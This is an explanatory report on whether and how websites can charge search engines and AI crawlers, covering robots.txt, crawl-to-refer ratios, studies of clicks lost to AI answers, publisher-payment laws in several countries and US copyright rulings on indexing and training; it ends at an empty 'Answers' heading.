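# Charging search engines and AI crawlers for access to websites

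## What does a search engine or AI crawler take from a website, and what did it give in return?

A web crawler, or bot, is a program that fetches web pages automatically. Search engines have run crawlers since the 1990s to copy pages into an index, the database they search when someone types a query. Website owners mostly accepted this without payment because search results sent them visitors, who saw advertisements and bought subscriptions. In the 2020s AI companies began running their own crawlers to collect text for training language models and to look up pages while answering a user's question. Search engines also began to show written answers above their links. Both changes give a site fewer visits for each page copied, and many owners now want money instead. The uses they could charge for depend on what a company copies, keeps and shows at each stage.

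### One article's path through a search engine

Suppose a local newspaper publishes a report on its city's budget. Google Search handles it in three stages, called crawling, indexing and serving. Google first finds the article by following a link from a page it already knows, such as the paper's front page, or from a list of pages the newspaper submits. Its crawler, Googlebot, then requests the page much as a browser would and downloads the text, images and video. Google also runs the page's JavaScript in a recent version of Chrome, since many sites load their text that way, and by then the newspaper's server has sent it one full copy of the article.

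In the next step, indexing, Google analyses the page's text, title and images, and groups the page with near-identical ones elsewhere, such as other newspapers' copies of the same agency story. It picks one page from the group as the version to show, and stores what it has collected in an index that Google says covers hundreds of billions of pages and other items. Google doesn't guarantee that it will index every page it crawls.

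When a reader searches for the budget vote, Google looks in its index, without going back to the newspaper's site, and ranks the matching pages by hundreds of factors. Although Google has processed the whole article, the reader sees only a title, a link and a snippet of a sentence or two. Google used to offer a "cached" link to its stored copy of the page, but has dropped that feature. To read the rest, the reader has to click through to the newspaper's site, and that click, the referral, is what the newspaper gets in return. Google doesn't accept payment to crawl a site more often or rank it higher.

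### The same article in an AI answer

AI systems use the article in two further ways. The first is grounding, in which a company retrieves pages when a user asks a question and feeds their text to a language model, which uses it to write an answer. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it introduced in 2024 at the top of many results pages, work this way. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) describes a custom version of Google's Gemini model working with the ordinary ranking system. Other companies use an index that a search crawler keeps up to date, or an agent that fetches a page live when a user asks about it. The reader gets a paragraph with a few links beside it. In Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), the median summary was 67 words long, and 88% of summaries cited three or more sources. If the summary includes the size of the budget, many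 readers have no reason to open the article.

Training gives readers even less to click on. A developer copies the article into a dataset with a vast number of other documents, and the training process adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to predict such text better. The developer can keep the dataset for the next model. Nobody outside the developer sees anything at this stage, and Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, notes that training fetches produce no referral by design. Cloudflare, a content delivery network that sits between websites and their visitors and handles more than 20% of the web, sorts crawlers by purpose. Its July 2026 report, *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear), put training at 52% of the crawler requests Cloudflare could classify, up from 22% in spring 2025.

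### What a site can express in robots.txt

The web's usual instrument for refusing a crawler is a text file named robots.txt, which Martijn Koster proposed in 1994. Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *RFC 9309*, turned it into a formal internet standard in 2022. The vocabulary is small. A site names a crawler and lists the paths that the crawler may or may not fetch:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
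User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

GPTBot is OpenAI's training crawler, and the slash covers every path on the site, so the first two lines are a request that it fetch nothing. The asterisk covers every crawler without its own group of rules, and those crawlers may fetch anything outside the drafts folder. If two rules match the same address, the one with the longer path applies, so adding a line that allows /drafts/budget/ would open that subfolder.

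These lines apply to a named crawler, whatever its operator then does with the page, so a site cannot use them to specify which uses it allows. Some operators reduce this problem by running separate crawlers. OpenAI, for example, uses GPTBot for training and OAI-SearchBot for search, and site owners do treat them differently. SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), a marketing-software vendor's digest of Cloudflare data, covers 4,367 robots.txt files from leading domains. Of these, 639 disallowed GPTBot and only 292 disallowed OAI-SearchBot, while 332 explicitly allowed OAI-SearchBot. Sites can make this distinction only where the operator runs separate crawlers, and Google uses the same crawler for search and for its AI features.

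The standard also has no field for a price and no way to check identity. A crawler's operator chooses the name it sends, and a dishonest operator can use the name of a browser. The file may have legal force, but it does not block requests by itself. Koster and colleagues state that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and advise sites that need real control to use something like a password.

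Refusing a crawl also differs from refusing a place in the index, which a site does by putting a noindex tag in the page's code or in the server's response. Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex* says that Google will drop such a page from its results entirely, even if other sites link to it. But Googlebot has to fetch the page to find the tag. If an editor tags the budget article and also blocks it in robots.txt, Googlebot never finds the tag, and the bare address can still appear in results because other pages link to it.

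The nosnippet tag lets a site limit what Google displays without leaving search results. According to Google's *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications*, it removes the extract from the page's listing and keeps the page's text from being used as direct input to AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search. A related tag, max-snippet, caps the number of characters Google can use for either purpose. A site that uses either tag to limit the AI answer also shortens or loses the extract in its ordinary listing. Google now also offers a separate opt-out. According to *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026), a site that uses it keeps its search rank but loses its citations in AI Overviews.

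### Access for visits

Chowdhury describes an unwritten bargain in which sites let crawlers read their pages, and the resulting indexes sent people back to those sites. Belson and Rhea explain in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals* that this bargain held because people still had to click through to read more than a short extract.

Belson and Rhea introduced Cloudflare's measure of the exchange, the crawl-to-refer ratio, in their post. The ratio is the number of HTML pages that a company's crawlers request from sites on Cloudflare's network, divided by the number of page requests that arrive from the company's own services. Cloudflare recognises the latter by the Referer header, which identifies the page a user came from. A ratio of 5 means five pages crawled for each visit sent back. In the table, the quarterly figures come from TechnologyChecker's *Search Engine Market Share Q3 2026*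 (2026) and the October figures from SEOmator; both took them from Cloudflare's public data service.

| Company | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Perplexity | 153 | 1,083 | 4,049 |
| OpenAI | 870 | 309 | 782 |
| Anthropic | 5,143 | 988 | 484 |

The ranking depends on the period chosen. Anthropic had by far the worst ratio of the four in spring but a better one than OpenAI by October, partly because its Claude assistant had begun to send visitors. Perplexity, an answer engine that links to its sources, saw its ratio worsen as its crawling grew much faster than its referrals. Small differences deserve little weight even where the numbers are steady. SEOmator's monthly figures for Google from July to September are 3.8, 4.2 and 3.7, so a quarterly ratio calculated from the same counts could not be 4.9.

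Some referrals also go uncounted. Belson and Rhea acknowledge that visits from Claude's app carry no Referer header, that other apps probably behave the same way, and that the ratios may therefore be too high by an unknown amount. The effect can be large. OpenAI's ratio more than doubled in October. That month, on SEOmator's own website, visits from ChatGPT rose 48%, while the share of them carrying the header fell from about half to almost nothing.

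Cloudflare, which publishes these figures, sells tools for blocking and charging crawlers, so it gains when the imbalance looks bad. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said in May 2025 that Google had gone from two pages crawled for each visitor it sent to fifteen in a decade. A year later, Cloudflare's own data put Google at five. Anthropic told Dataconomy (2025) that it could not confirm Cloudflare's figures for its crawlers. Still, these objections don't account for the whole gap between search and AI companies. Even if Cloudflare had missed nine of every ten visits that Claude referred, Anthropic's October ratio would be about 48, more than ten times Google's.

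### Clicks lost on the results page

Google's low ratio is weak evidence that its bargain with websites is intact. If Google sent a fifth fewer visitors and crawled as before, its ratio would rise only from 5 to a little over 6. That is a small change compared with the swing that Search Engine Land reports, from about 3 to about 30 and back within the first seven months of 2025. Most of the visits at stake come from Google, which sent 89% of the search referrals that Cloudflare observed in the third quarter of 2026, while ChatGPT sent well under 1%. To find out whether AI answers reduce visits to sites, researchers have to observe people as they search.

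Pew Research Center analyzed the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to share it. In March 2025, the participants made 68,879 distinct Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages with one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one.

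In a statement quoted by PPC Land, Google dismissed the study for "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". Part of the criticism is valid, because Pew reran people's March searches in April instead of recording what they saw. It assumed that any summary that appeared in April had also appeared in March. Search Engine Journal correctly objected that AI results vary by user and by day, but if the resulting errors were random, they would have mixed the two groups and made the gap look smaller than it was. Pew also tracked only the first three links cited in each summary, so the 1% may be a little low.

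A more serious difficulty is that Google shows summaries for particular kinds of search. Some 60% of queries beginning with a word such as "who" or "why" produced one, and people who want a quick fact may click less even without a summary. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalysed the Pew data using a statistical model that allowed for the length and form of the query and for each person's own habits. The gap remained, and for a short keyword search the odds of a click were roughly half as high when a summary appeared. They make no causal claim, because nobody had assigned the summaries at random.

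*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomized experiment. In January 2026, Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a Chrome extension and were randomly assigned to three groups. For one group, the extension changed nothing. For another, it removed AI Overviews as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the space. A third group got AI Mode for every search, but many of its members dropped out. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it. This is a 38% reduction, which a June revision of the paper changed to 39.8%, according to PPC Land. On searches that didn't trigger an Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the Overviews caused the difference. People did not make up for the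 lost clicks by searching more, and those whose Overviews were hidden rated their searches just as highly as those who saw them.

Overviews appeared on 42% of the searches in this experiment, so sites lost roughly one click for every ten Google searches. The experiment followed paid volunteers on desktop computers for two weeks, and the figure may differ on phones. It will also differ between sites, because the extra clicks went mainly to the top three results. A newspaper that ranks eighth had fewer clicks to lose. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) points to a loss for Wikipedia too, but contrasts this with other research in which AI Overviews increased activity on Reddit.

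### Four things to charge for

A newspaper that wants money to replace the lost visits could ask for it at four points, each of which has its own unit of charge and can be switched off separately.

The fetch is the easiest to count, because the newspaper's own server logs it. The newspaper can refuse it in robots.txt or block it outright. The fetch's value is hard to know in advance, because one fetch of the budget story may be used in thousands of answers or none.

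A page stays in the index until the search engine drops it or the publisher removes it with a noindex tag. The newspaper also benefits from being listed, since without the listing it gets no visits from search. A publisher's demand for payment is weakest where the other side can respond by leaving the page out.

Using a page's content in an answer replaces visits more directly than any other use. A site can stop this on Google with the nosnippet tag or Google's newer opt-out. But the use takes place on the answer engine's computers, so a newspaper that wanted to be paid each time its reporting contributed to an answer would depend on the engine to report how often that happened.

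The newspaper also cannot see its stories being used for training, and one copy can be used to train several models. It can block crawlers that their operators have labelled as training crawlers. If it doesn't, its log records a request from GPTBot on the morning the budget story appeared, but no later entry shows whether OpenAI trained on the story.

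## What happened when publishers asked search engines to pay?

Newspaper publishers were asking search engines for money, or for more say over how their articles appeared, long before AI answers existed. Most of the early disputes concerned headlines and extracts, and many involved Google News, which launched in 2002. The service gathers headlines and opening lines from many papers and links to the full articles. Publishers could always leave the index, but *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (Calzada and Gil, 2016) explains that most wanted to stay in it and be paid as well.

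### Requests that search engines could ignore

In 2006 a group of publishers' associations, including the World Association of Newspapers, proposed the Automated Content Access Protocol (ACAP). It extended robots.txt so that publishers could give separate instructions for indexing a page, keeping a copy and displaying an extract. ACAP didn't set a price, but publishers could have used it to let search engines index a page while refusing to let them display extracts unless they paid.

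The associations released the first version of ACAP in November 2007. In March 2008 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, said it didn't fit the way Google's systems worked, and Google, Yahoo and Microsoft restated their support for robots.txt. Only Exalead, a small French search engine, said it would adopt ACAP. Schmidt's technical objection may have been sincere, but Google also had no commercial reason to agree, because compliance was voluntary and publishers kept admitting its crawler whether or not it obeyed the new instructions. A search engine that accepted ACAP would also have had to follow instructions written partly as legal terms, which the law professor Beth Noveck warned would lead to lawsuits.

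Copiepresse, an association of French- and German-language Belgian newspapers, sued Google in 2006, and the courts barred Google News from linking to its members without their consent. An appeals court upheld the ban in 2011. Google then also removed the papers from its ordinary search results, and restored them within days once Copiepresse agreed not to treat those listings as a breach of the ruling. According to Calzada and Gil, Google let the papers back into Google News in December 2012 on condition that they brought no more copyright claims, and the two sides agreed to promote each other's services.

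News Corp, the owner of *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Times* of London, looked for another search engine to pay it. In November 2009 its chairman, Rupert Murdoch, said in a television interview that he might remove the company's sites from Google. Two weeks later the *Financial Times* reported that News Corp and Microsoft had discussed a deal in which Microsoft would pay News Corp to do so. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had launched that summer and handled about a tenth of US searches, while Google handled about two-thirds.

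The talks produced no announced deal, and one would have been hard to justify financially. Bing could already index News Corp's sites for free, so Microsoft would have been paying only to keep them out of Google. It would have had to compensate News Corp for all the visits lost from Google, and would have earned that money back only if people switched to Bing to find the missing papers. *The Times* did hide its articles from search engines when it introduced a paywall in 2010, but two years later it let Google show their opening sentences.

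### Germany's right to charge and Google's free licence

German press publishers asked parliament for a new right over their articles, which took effect on 1 August 2013. Search engines and news aggregators then needed a publisher's permission to display its articles commercially, except for single words and very short extracts. Publishers set up a collecting society, VG Media, to negotiate and collect the fees. In October 2014, it cut its demand to 6% of the relevant revenue.

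The law also let publishers waive the fee, and Google asked them to. Those that agreed kept their normal listings. More than 200 refused, and from 23 October 2014 Google showed their articles with shorter extracts, which it could do without paying because the law exempted very short extracts. Those publishers soon gave in and granted Google a free licence.

Calzada and Gil studied how holding out affected visits to the publishers' sites. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in visits to the affected sites with the change over the same period at similar sites elsewhere. The version of *What Do News Aggregators Do?* published in the journal *Marketing Science* found no significant effect across all the publishers that held out. But visits to sites controlled by Axel Springer, the large publisher that had campaigned hardest for the law, fell by 8%. Axel Springer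 itself said that Google searches sent almost 40% fewer visitors to the four sites on which it had restricted extracts. The study's 2016 draft estimated that search visits to the company's outlets fell by only 10%.

Even the smaller loss was hard to bear, because rival papers were still appearing in full. Calzada and Gil think that some of Axel Springer's missing readers went to those rivals, and that the company gave in partly because its best-known titles were falling in the national traffic rankings. Readers would have had fewer alternatives if every German paper had held out, but each paper did better by giving in early.

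Smaller aggregators got no such licence. *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption* (Athey, Mobius and Pal, 2021) reports that GMX, Web.de and T-Online cut back or closed their news services from August 2014. The law, which publishers had sought mainly because of Google, therefore left Google News unchanged and weakened its competitors. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the German law was unenforceable because Germany had not notified the European Commission before passing it. By then the law had brought publishers no significant revenue.

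### Spain's compulsory fee

In Spain, a reform that took effect in January 2015 required anyone who posted links with extracts of news articles to pay the publisher a fee, which the publisher could not waive. According to Calzada and Gil, the rule was meant to coordinate publishers, because if the fee had been voluntary, one paper could have made a private deal with Google and left its rivals at a disadvantage. AEDE, the association of the big daily papers, had lobbied for the law. A second association, AEEPP, opposed it, and the competition regulator partly opposed it.

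Google closed Google News in Spain on 16 December 2014, before the compulsory fee applied, but kept Google Search running there. It said the news service carried no advertising and could not support the cost. Yahoo and Bing closed their Spanish news services too, so the fee brought in nothing from the companies AEDE had most wanted to charge. AEDE then urged the government to find a solution with Google, and some of its large members said they would waive the fee, although the law did not allow this.

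The closure gave economists an unusually clean test of whether Google News had been taking readers from newspapers or sending readers to them. Athey and colleagues used browsing records that Spanish users of Microsoft software had agreed to share. They paired each of 2,317 people who had used Google News with someone who had not, but who read the same amount and the same kinds of news after the closure. Since both groups were by then finding news by the same means, people who read alike probably had similar tastes. The researchers could therefore attribute any difference between the groups before the closure to Google News.

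Before the closure, the Google News users had read about 20% more news, counting pages on Google News itself, and had viewed about 10% more pages on publishers' sites. The gains went almost entirely to smaller outlets:

| Extra page views among Google News users while the service was open | All pages | Articles | Front and section pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 largest outlets | 2% (not significant) | 20% | −14% |
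| Smaller outlets | 26% | 45% | 5% (not significant) |

These percentages are relative to reading without Google News. Relative to reading with it, smaller outlets lost a little under a quarter of their page views from these readers when the service closed. The readers had used Google News to find breaking stories, politics and other hard news, and topics that their favourite papers covered badly, and they replaced only part of that reading. The large papers lost article views too, but people went back to their front pages, which Athey and colleagues note bring in a large share of advertising revenue. The law therefore mostly hurt the smaller competitors of the big dailies that had asked for it.

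Calzada and Gil studied how the same event affected news outlets, using traffic estimates from the analytics company SimilarWeb. Copyright Evidence's catalogue entry, *Calzada and Gil (2016)*, lists 151 sites in the data, 50 of them Spanish. The published study found that daily visits to the Spanish outlets fell by 8% to 14%. The comparison was with outlets in France and Italy, where Google News stayed open, according to INFORMS's *News Aggregator Websites Play Critical Role in Driving Readers* (2020). Outlets with fewer visitors lost more. Calzada and Gil also found signs that advertising revenue had dropped.

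The two results agree less well than Athey and colleagues imply by treating them as almost identical. Athey and colleagues studied only people who had used Google News, whereas Calzada and Gil counted everyone's visits. If Google News users read a tenth less and everyone else carried on as before, an outlet's total should have fallen by less than a tenth. The studies also conflict on direct visits. Athey and colleagues found that Google News users went straight to newspapers' sites more often after the closure, but Calzada and Gil's draft reports that direct visits to Spanish outlets fell by 14%. Calzada and Gil suggest that Google News had introduced readers to papers that they later visited on their own. Spanish traffic may also have been falling for some unrelated reason, in which case their estimate is too high. It is more certain that outlets lost traffic than how much they lost, because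 the two studies used very different methods and both found a loss that was larger at small outlets.

Calzada and Gil concluded from this evidence that publishers and aggregators should negotiate their own terms, according to Smith School of Business' *A Google tax may be a bad idea after all*. Spain allowed such individual deals in 2021, and Google News reopened there in June 2022. Google News gave readers a reason to click, whereas AI Overviews reduced clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, so none of this shows that AI answers help publishers.

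### France and the order to negotiate

French publishers obtained money from Google without a law requiring it to pay. In 2012 they pressed the government for a link fee, and Google threatened to close its French news service. In February 2013 the publishers dropped the demand and Google set up a €60 million fund for digital publishing projects in France. Two years later it promised €150 million for projects across Europe. Calzada and Gil describe Google's general strategy as lobbying against link fees while spending money to win publishers over.

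In 2019, Article 15 of the EU's copyright directive gave press publishers a right much like Germany's. For two years after publication, online services need a publisher's permission to reuse its articles. The right does not cover links or "very short extracts". France was the first country to put Article 15 into national law, and Google responded as it had in Germany, saying it would show French articles without extracts unless publishers allowed them for free. Most publishers allowed them.

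This time publishers complained to the national competition authority, which found in April 2020 that Google had probably abused its dominant position. It ordered Google to negotiate payment in good faith with any publisher that asked. During negotiations, Google had to leave the indexing, ranking and display of the publisher's articles unchanged, so it could no longer shorten extracts and wait for the publisher to give way.

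Within a year, in January 2021, Google agreed on a framework for paying an alliance of French newspapers. According to documents leaked soon afterwards, the deal was worth $76 million over three years for 121 publications, part of it in return for a promise not to sue. That July the authority fined Google €500 million for how it had negotiated. In 2022 Google made formal commitments for five years, including arbitration if talks over price failed, so they still applied in late 2026. The authority fined it another €250 million in March 2024 for breaking them. Among other things, Google had trained its chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, on publishers' articles without telling them. The two fines together came to roughly ten times the value of the first newspaper agreement, so the amount Google paid publishers is a poor measure of how much pressure was needed to make it pay.

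### Australia's code and its replacement

Australia addressed the imbalance in bargaining power without changing copyright law. Under its News Media Bargaining Code of February 2021, the treasurer could designate a platform, which then had to negotiate with news businesses. If the two sides could not agree, an arbitrator would choose one of their final offers and could not set a figure in between. An extreme offer was likely to lose, so both sides had a reason to make a moderate one.

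Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia. Microsoft told the government it would be glad for Bing to take over, and Google stayed and signed deals with publishers. Facebook removed news for about a week, restored it after the government softened the bill, and then signed deals as well. The treasurer never designated any company under the resulting law. Rod Sims, who led the competition regulator at the time, put the deals' total value at more than A$200 million a year, though their terms were confidential. Much of Google's money was for News Showcase, a product in which publishers supply panels of selected stories, rather than for ordinary search results.

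The code applied only to platforms that carried news, so a platform could avoid it by dropping news, as Facebook had already found. In March 2024 Facebook's owner, now called Meta, said that it would not renew its deals. The government responded with a levy called the News Bargaining Incentive. In June 2026 the draft set the rate at 2.25%. *The News Bargaining Incentive is put on ice* (Gray, 2026) notes that the White House had called the levy "foreign extortion". Parliament still passed the law on 20 August (Reuters, *Australia passes law to levy tech giants that fail to pay*, 2026).

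The final rate is 2.5% of a platform's local advertising revenue, or A$25 million on revenue of A$1 billion. Deals with publishers reduce the charge, according to AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (2026), so a platform gains by negotiating. *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company needs deals with eight news businesses to avoid the charge. It also reports that the four companies are liable whether or not they carry news, so Meta can no longer avoid paying by blocking it.

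Because the platform's use of news no longer determines what it owes, politicians have to decide who should get the money, and the last arguments before the vote were about how to divide it. AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026) describes how the government lowered the cap on any one outlet's share of a platform's levy from 25% to 17%, then restored it to 25% after Nine and News Corp objected. The two companies argued that the lower cap undervalued the businesses that employ the most journalists. For smaller publishers, the final law raised a bonus for regional journalists and underserved communities from 10% to 20%.

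### Canada, where one company paid and the other left

Like Australia's law, Canada's Online News Act of 2023 required platforms to bargain with publishers but let them avoid it by removing news. Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada that summer and has not restored it. Google also threatened to remove Canadian news, then agreed to pay C$100 million a year in exchange for being exempt from bargaining with each outlet. Officials had earlier estimated that the government's draft rules would cost Google about C$172 million a year, so the threat seems to have reduced what Google paid. The Canadian Journalism Collective, an independent body, distributes the money. The agreement runs until 2029, according to *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026) on MediaPolicy.ca, a blog on Canadian media policy.

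The Act was still in force in early December 2026, but its future was doubtful. The Canadian Press' *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026) summarises a Politico report that Meta and the government had almost reached an agreement before trade talks with the United States collapsed in August. Meta would have stopped blocking news, pursued commercial deals with publishers and paid for two jobs at the collective. In return, it would have received an exemption like Google's without having to pay the C$100 million. The report relied on one unnamed official, and the culture minister would not discuss it.

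Meta's Canadian policy director, Rachel Curran, told Politico in November that trade talks would "very likely" settle the dispute over the Online News Act and that the company hoped to bring news back by the end of the year. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, thought the remark was a pressure tactic. Unions and publishers are lobbying against concessions to Meta. Unifor's letter *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), published on 2 December, urges the minister to reject any exemption for the company.

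Meanwhile, taxpayers have taken on more of the cost. Geist (2026) argues in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants* that the government has largely abandoned its policy of making platforms pay. Its 2026 budget contained about C$1.5 billion in new or renewed support for culture and news, including half a billion in tax credits for journalists' wages. Google's annual payment is much smaller, but publishers would not otherwise have had that money.

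### What the companies paid for

The platforms paid when leaving would have cost them more. Google News carried no advertising in Spain, so Google lost little by closing it there. Search is Google's main business, and although Google threatened to withdraw it from Australia, it never did. Meta decided it could do without news in Canada and paid publishers there nothing. Germany's law left Google an easier option than closing a service, which was to shorten the extracts and wait. Publishers in France had the same right, but Google paid them only after the competition authority had blocked that option.

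The French fund of 2013 fits this pattern less well, since Google paid without any binding order. But Google paid to head off a law, and it could set the sum in advance. No publisher in any of these countries got money by individually threatening to leave Google.

None of these payments was a charge for indexing. French publishers sold permission to reuse their text, mainly in extracts. Google's Australian deals paid largely for a separate news product. In Canada, Google pays a flat annual sum for exemption from a bargaining process, and Australia's new levy depends on advertising sales. Neither amount depends on how many newspaper pages Google crawls. Spain's fee was closer to a charge for listing an article, but the large aggregators closed their services before paying it.

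The newer laws also fit AI poorly. Australia's levy does not cover AI platforms, so a company such as OpenAI owes nothing under it, even if its models use Australian articles. In Canada, a parliamentary committee has recommended that the government consider updating the Online News Act to deal with AI. MediaPolicy.ca points out that the Act is built around links, which Google is replacing with AI answers, and expects Google to raise this when its C$100 million agreement is up for renewal in 2029.

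## Does copying a page to index it, answer from it or train on it need the owner's permission?

Copyright gives the owner of an article the exclusive right to copy it, and a crawler copies every page it fetches. But every country's law allows some copying without permission. A copyright licence is in effect a promise not to sue, so a site can sell one only for a use that would otherwise infringe. US courts have let search engines copy works to index them, have disagreed about training, and have hardly begun to rule on AI answers. EU law lets commercial developers train on pages they can lawfully access unless the owner objects, while UK law has no such exception for commercial training.

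### Indexing and the four fair use factors

US law excuses copying that counts as "fair use". The Copyright Act lists four factors for a judge to weigh:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the work, since copyright covers fiction and art more strongly than factual writing;
- how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was;
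- the effect of the use on the market for the work or on its value, known as the fourth factor.

When judges consider purpose, they ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work instead of replacing it. Search engines have won mainly on this point and on the effect of their use on the market for the work.

In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003), the photographer Leslie Kelly sued Arriba, an image search engine. Arriba's crawler had copied full-size photographs from his website, made small, low-resolution thumbnails and deleted the large copies. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the thumbnails were fair use. The court reasoned that they served a different purpose from the photographs because they helped people find pictures. The photographs were creative, which counted slightly in Kelly's favour. Arriba had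 copied whole images, but the court treated this as neutral because users could not have recognised them otherwise. The thumbnails did not harm the market for the photographs, since they were too poor in quality to replace them and led people to Kelly's site.

In *Field v. Google* (2006), a federal court in Nevada ruled that Google had not infringed copyright by offering "cached" copies of whole web pages. Blake Field, a lawyer, had posted 51 of his writings online and sued over Google's copies of them. He knew that a tag in his pages would have prevented the copies and chose not to use it, so the court found that he had impliedly given Google a licence. It also found fair use, noting that Field gave his writings away and had no evidence that search engines paid for permission to cache pages or were ever likely to. The court added that Google itself had not made the copy in the sense that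 direct infringement requires, because its computers responded automatically when a user clicked on a cached link.

Perfect 10, which sold nude photographs, had better evidence of a market because it also licensed small versions for mobile phones. Google had indexed copies that other websites had posted without permission, and the trial judge thought Google's thumbnails might replace the phone versions. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), the Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling because there was no evidence that anyone had downloaded a thumbnail to a phone.

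*Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) went furthest in allowing copying without permission. Google had scanned more than 20 million library books, many still in copyright, and let people search them. The Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, accepted this because Google displayed so little of each book. A search showed at most three snippets from a book, each about an eighth of a page, and Google permanently withheld parts of every book. Researchers working for the authors spent weeks trying to piece books together and never got more than 16% of one, in scattered fragments. The court also held that if a student found the year Franklin Roosevelt contracted polio in a snippet and so didn't buy the book, the lost sale would not count, because the author had no copyright in the date.

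These rulings leave a US website with little chance of suing successfully over an ordinary search index with short extracts.

A company that calls itself a search engine can still lose, however. Meltwater, a media-monitoring company, crawled news sites and sent paying clients the stories that matched their keywords. Each result contained the headline, the opening words and a passage around the keyword. The Associated Press (AP), the US news agency, sued over 33 articles, and in *AP v. Meltwater* (2013) a federal court in New York rejected Meltwater's fair use defence. Meltwater had taken between 4.5% and 61% of each article, usually including the opening sentence, on which reporters spend the most effort. Its clients clicked through to only about 0.08% of the stories, and the court concluded that they were using the extracts in place of the articles. Rival clipping services were paying AP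 for the same material. AP and Meltwater settled a few months later.

The Supreme Court has since made it harder to rely on a new purpose. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), it held that licensing Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine had much the same purpose as the photograph he had worked from, which also illustrated magazine stories. An index still has a different purpose from the articles in it, but that is harder to argue for a service that gives readers the information in an article.

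### Training

Courts have ruled on training in three leading US cases, and the developer lost in the only one to reach an appeals court. The start-up Ross Intelligence built a search tool for lawyers that competed with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explains in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that a contractor for Ross used thousands of headnotes to write the questions in about 25,000 training memos. Each memo paired a legal question with better and worse answers from court opinions. The finished tool quoted only the opinions, which are not copyrighted.

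Ross still lost on 29 September 2026, when the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware and neighbouring states, upheld a ruling that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Ross had used them "for a highly similar purpose" and aspired to compete directly with Westlaw. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. The objection has some force, since Westlaw tells its editors to stay close to the judge's language.

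The decision may not apply to chatbots. Ross's system did not generate text, and it competed with Westlaw more directly than a general chatbot does with a book (Jahner 2026, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*). According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expected litigants in generative AI cases to test its reasoning almost at once.

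Two trial judges in San Francisco ruled on generative models within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training the Claude models on books was fair use, and called it exceedingly transformative. He also accepted Anthropic's scanning of printed books it had bought. But he held that Anthropic's downloading of millions more from pirate sites to build a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. A judge gave final approval in July 2026, and AP (2026) put the payment at about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) described the settlement as the largest known in a US copyright case.

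That sum is weak evidence of what a web page is worth for training, because Anthropic was paying to end a claim about pirated copies and had already won on training itself. A newspaper that serves its articles free to anyone who asks could not easily claim that a crawler had pirated them. Because of the settlement, no appeals court will review Alsup's ruling.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, 13 authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on training but wrote that the authors had argued the case badly. He thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing works even if it never repeats a sentence from the originals. The authors had offered almost no evidence of this "market dilution". The ruling bound only those 13 because they had not sued on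 behalf of other writers. It did not decide their claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them.

A larger ruling is pending in New York, where *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 and other news publishers have joined the litigation. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. Both sides have asked the judge to decide fair use without a trial, and he had not ruled by the start of November 2026. The US government supports OpenAI, arguing that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The publishers reply that OpenAI and Microsoft want to be free to copy entire articles, as Law360 reports in *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's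 Fair Use Arguments*.

### Answers

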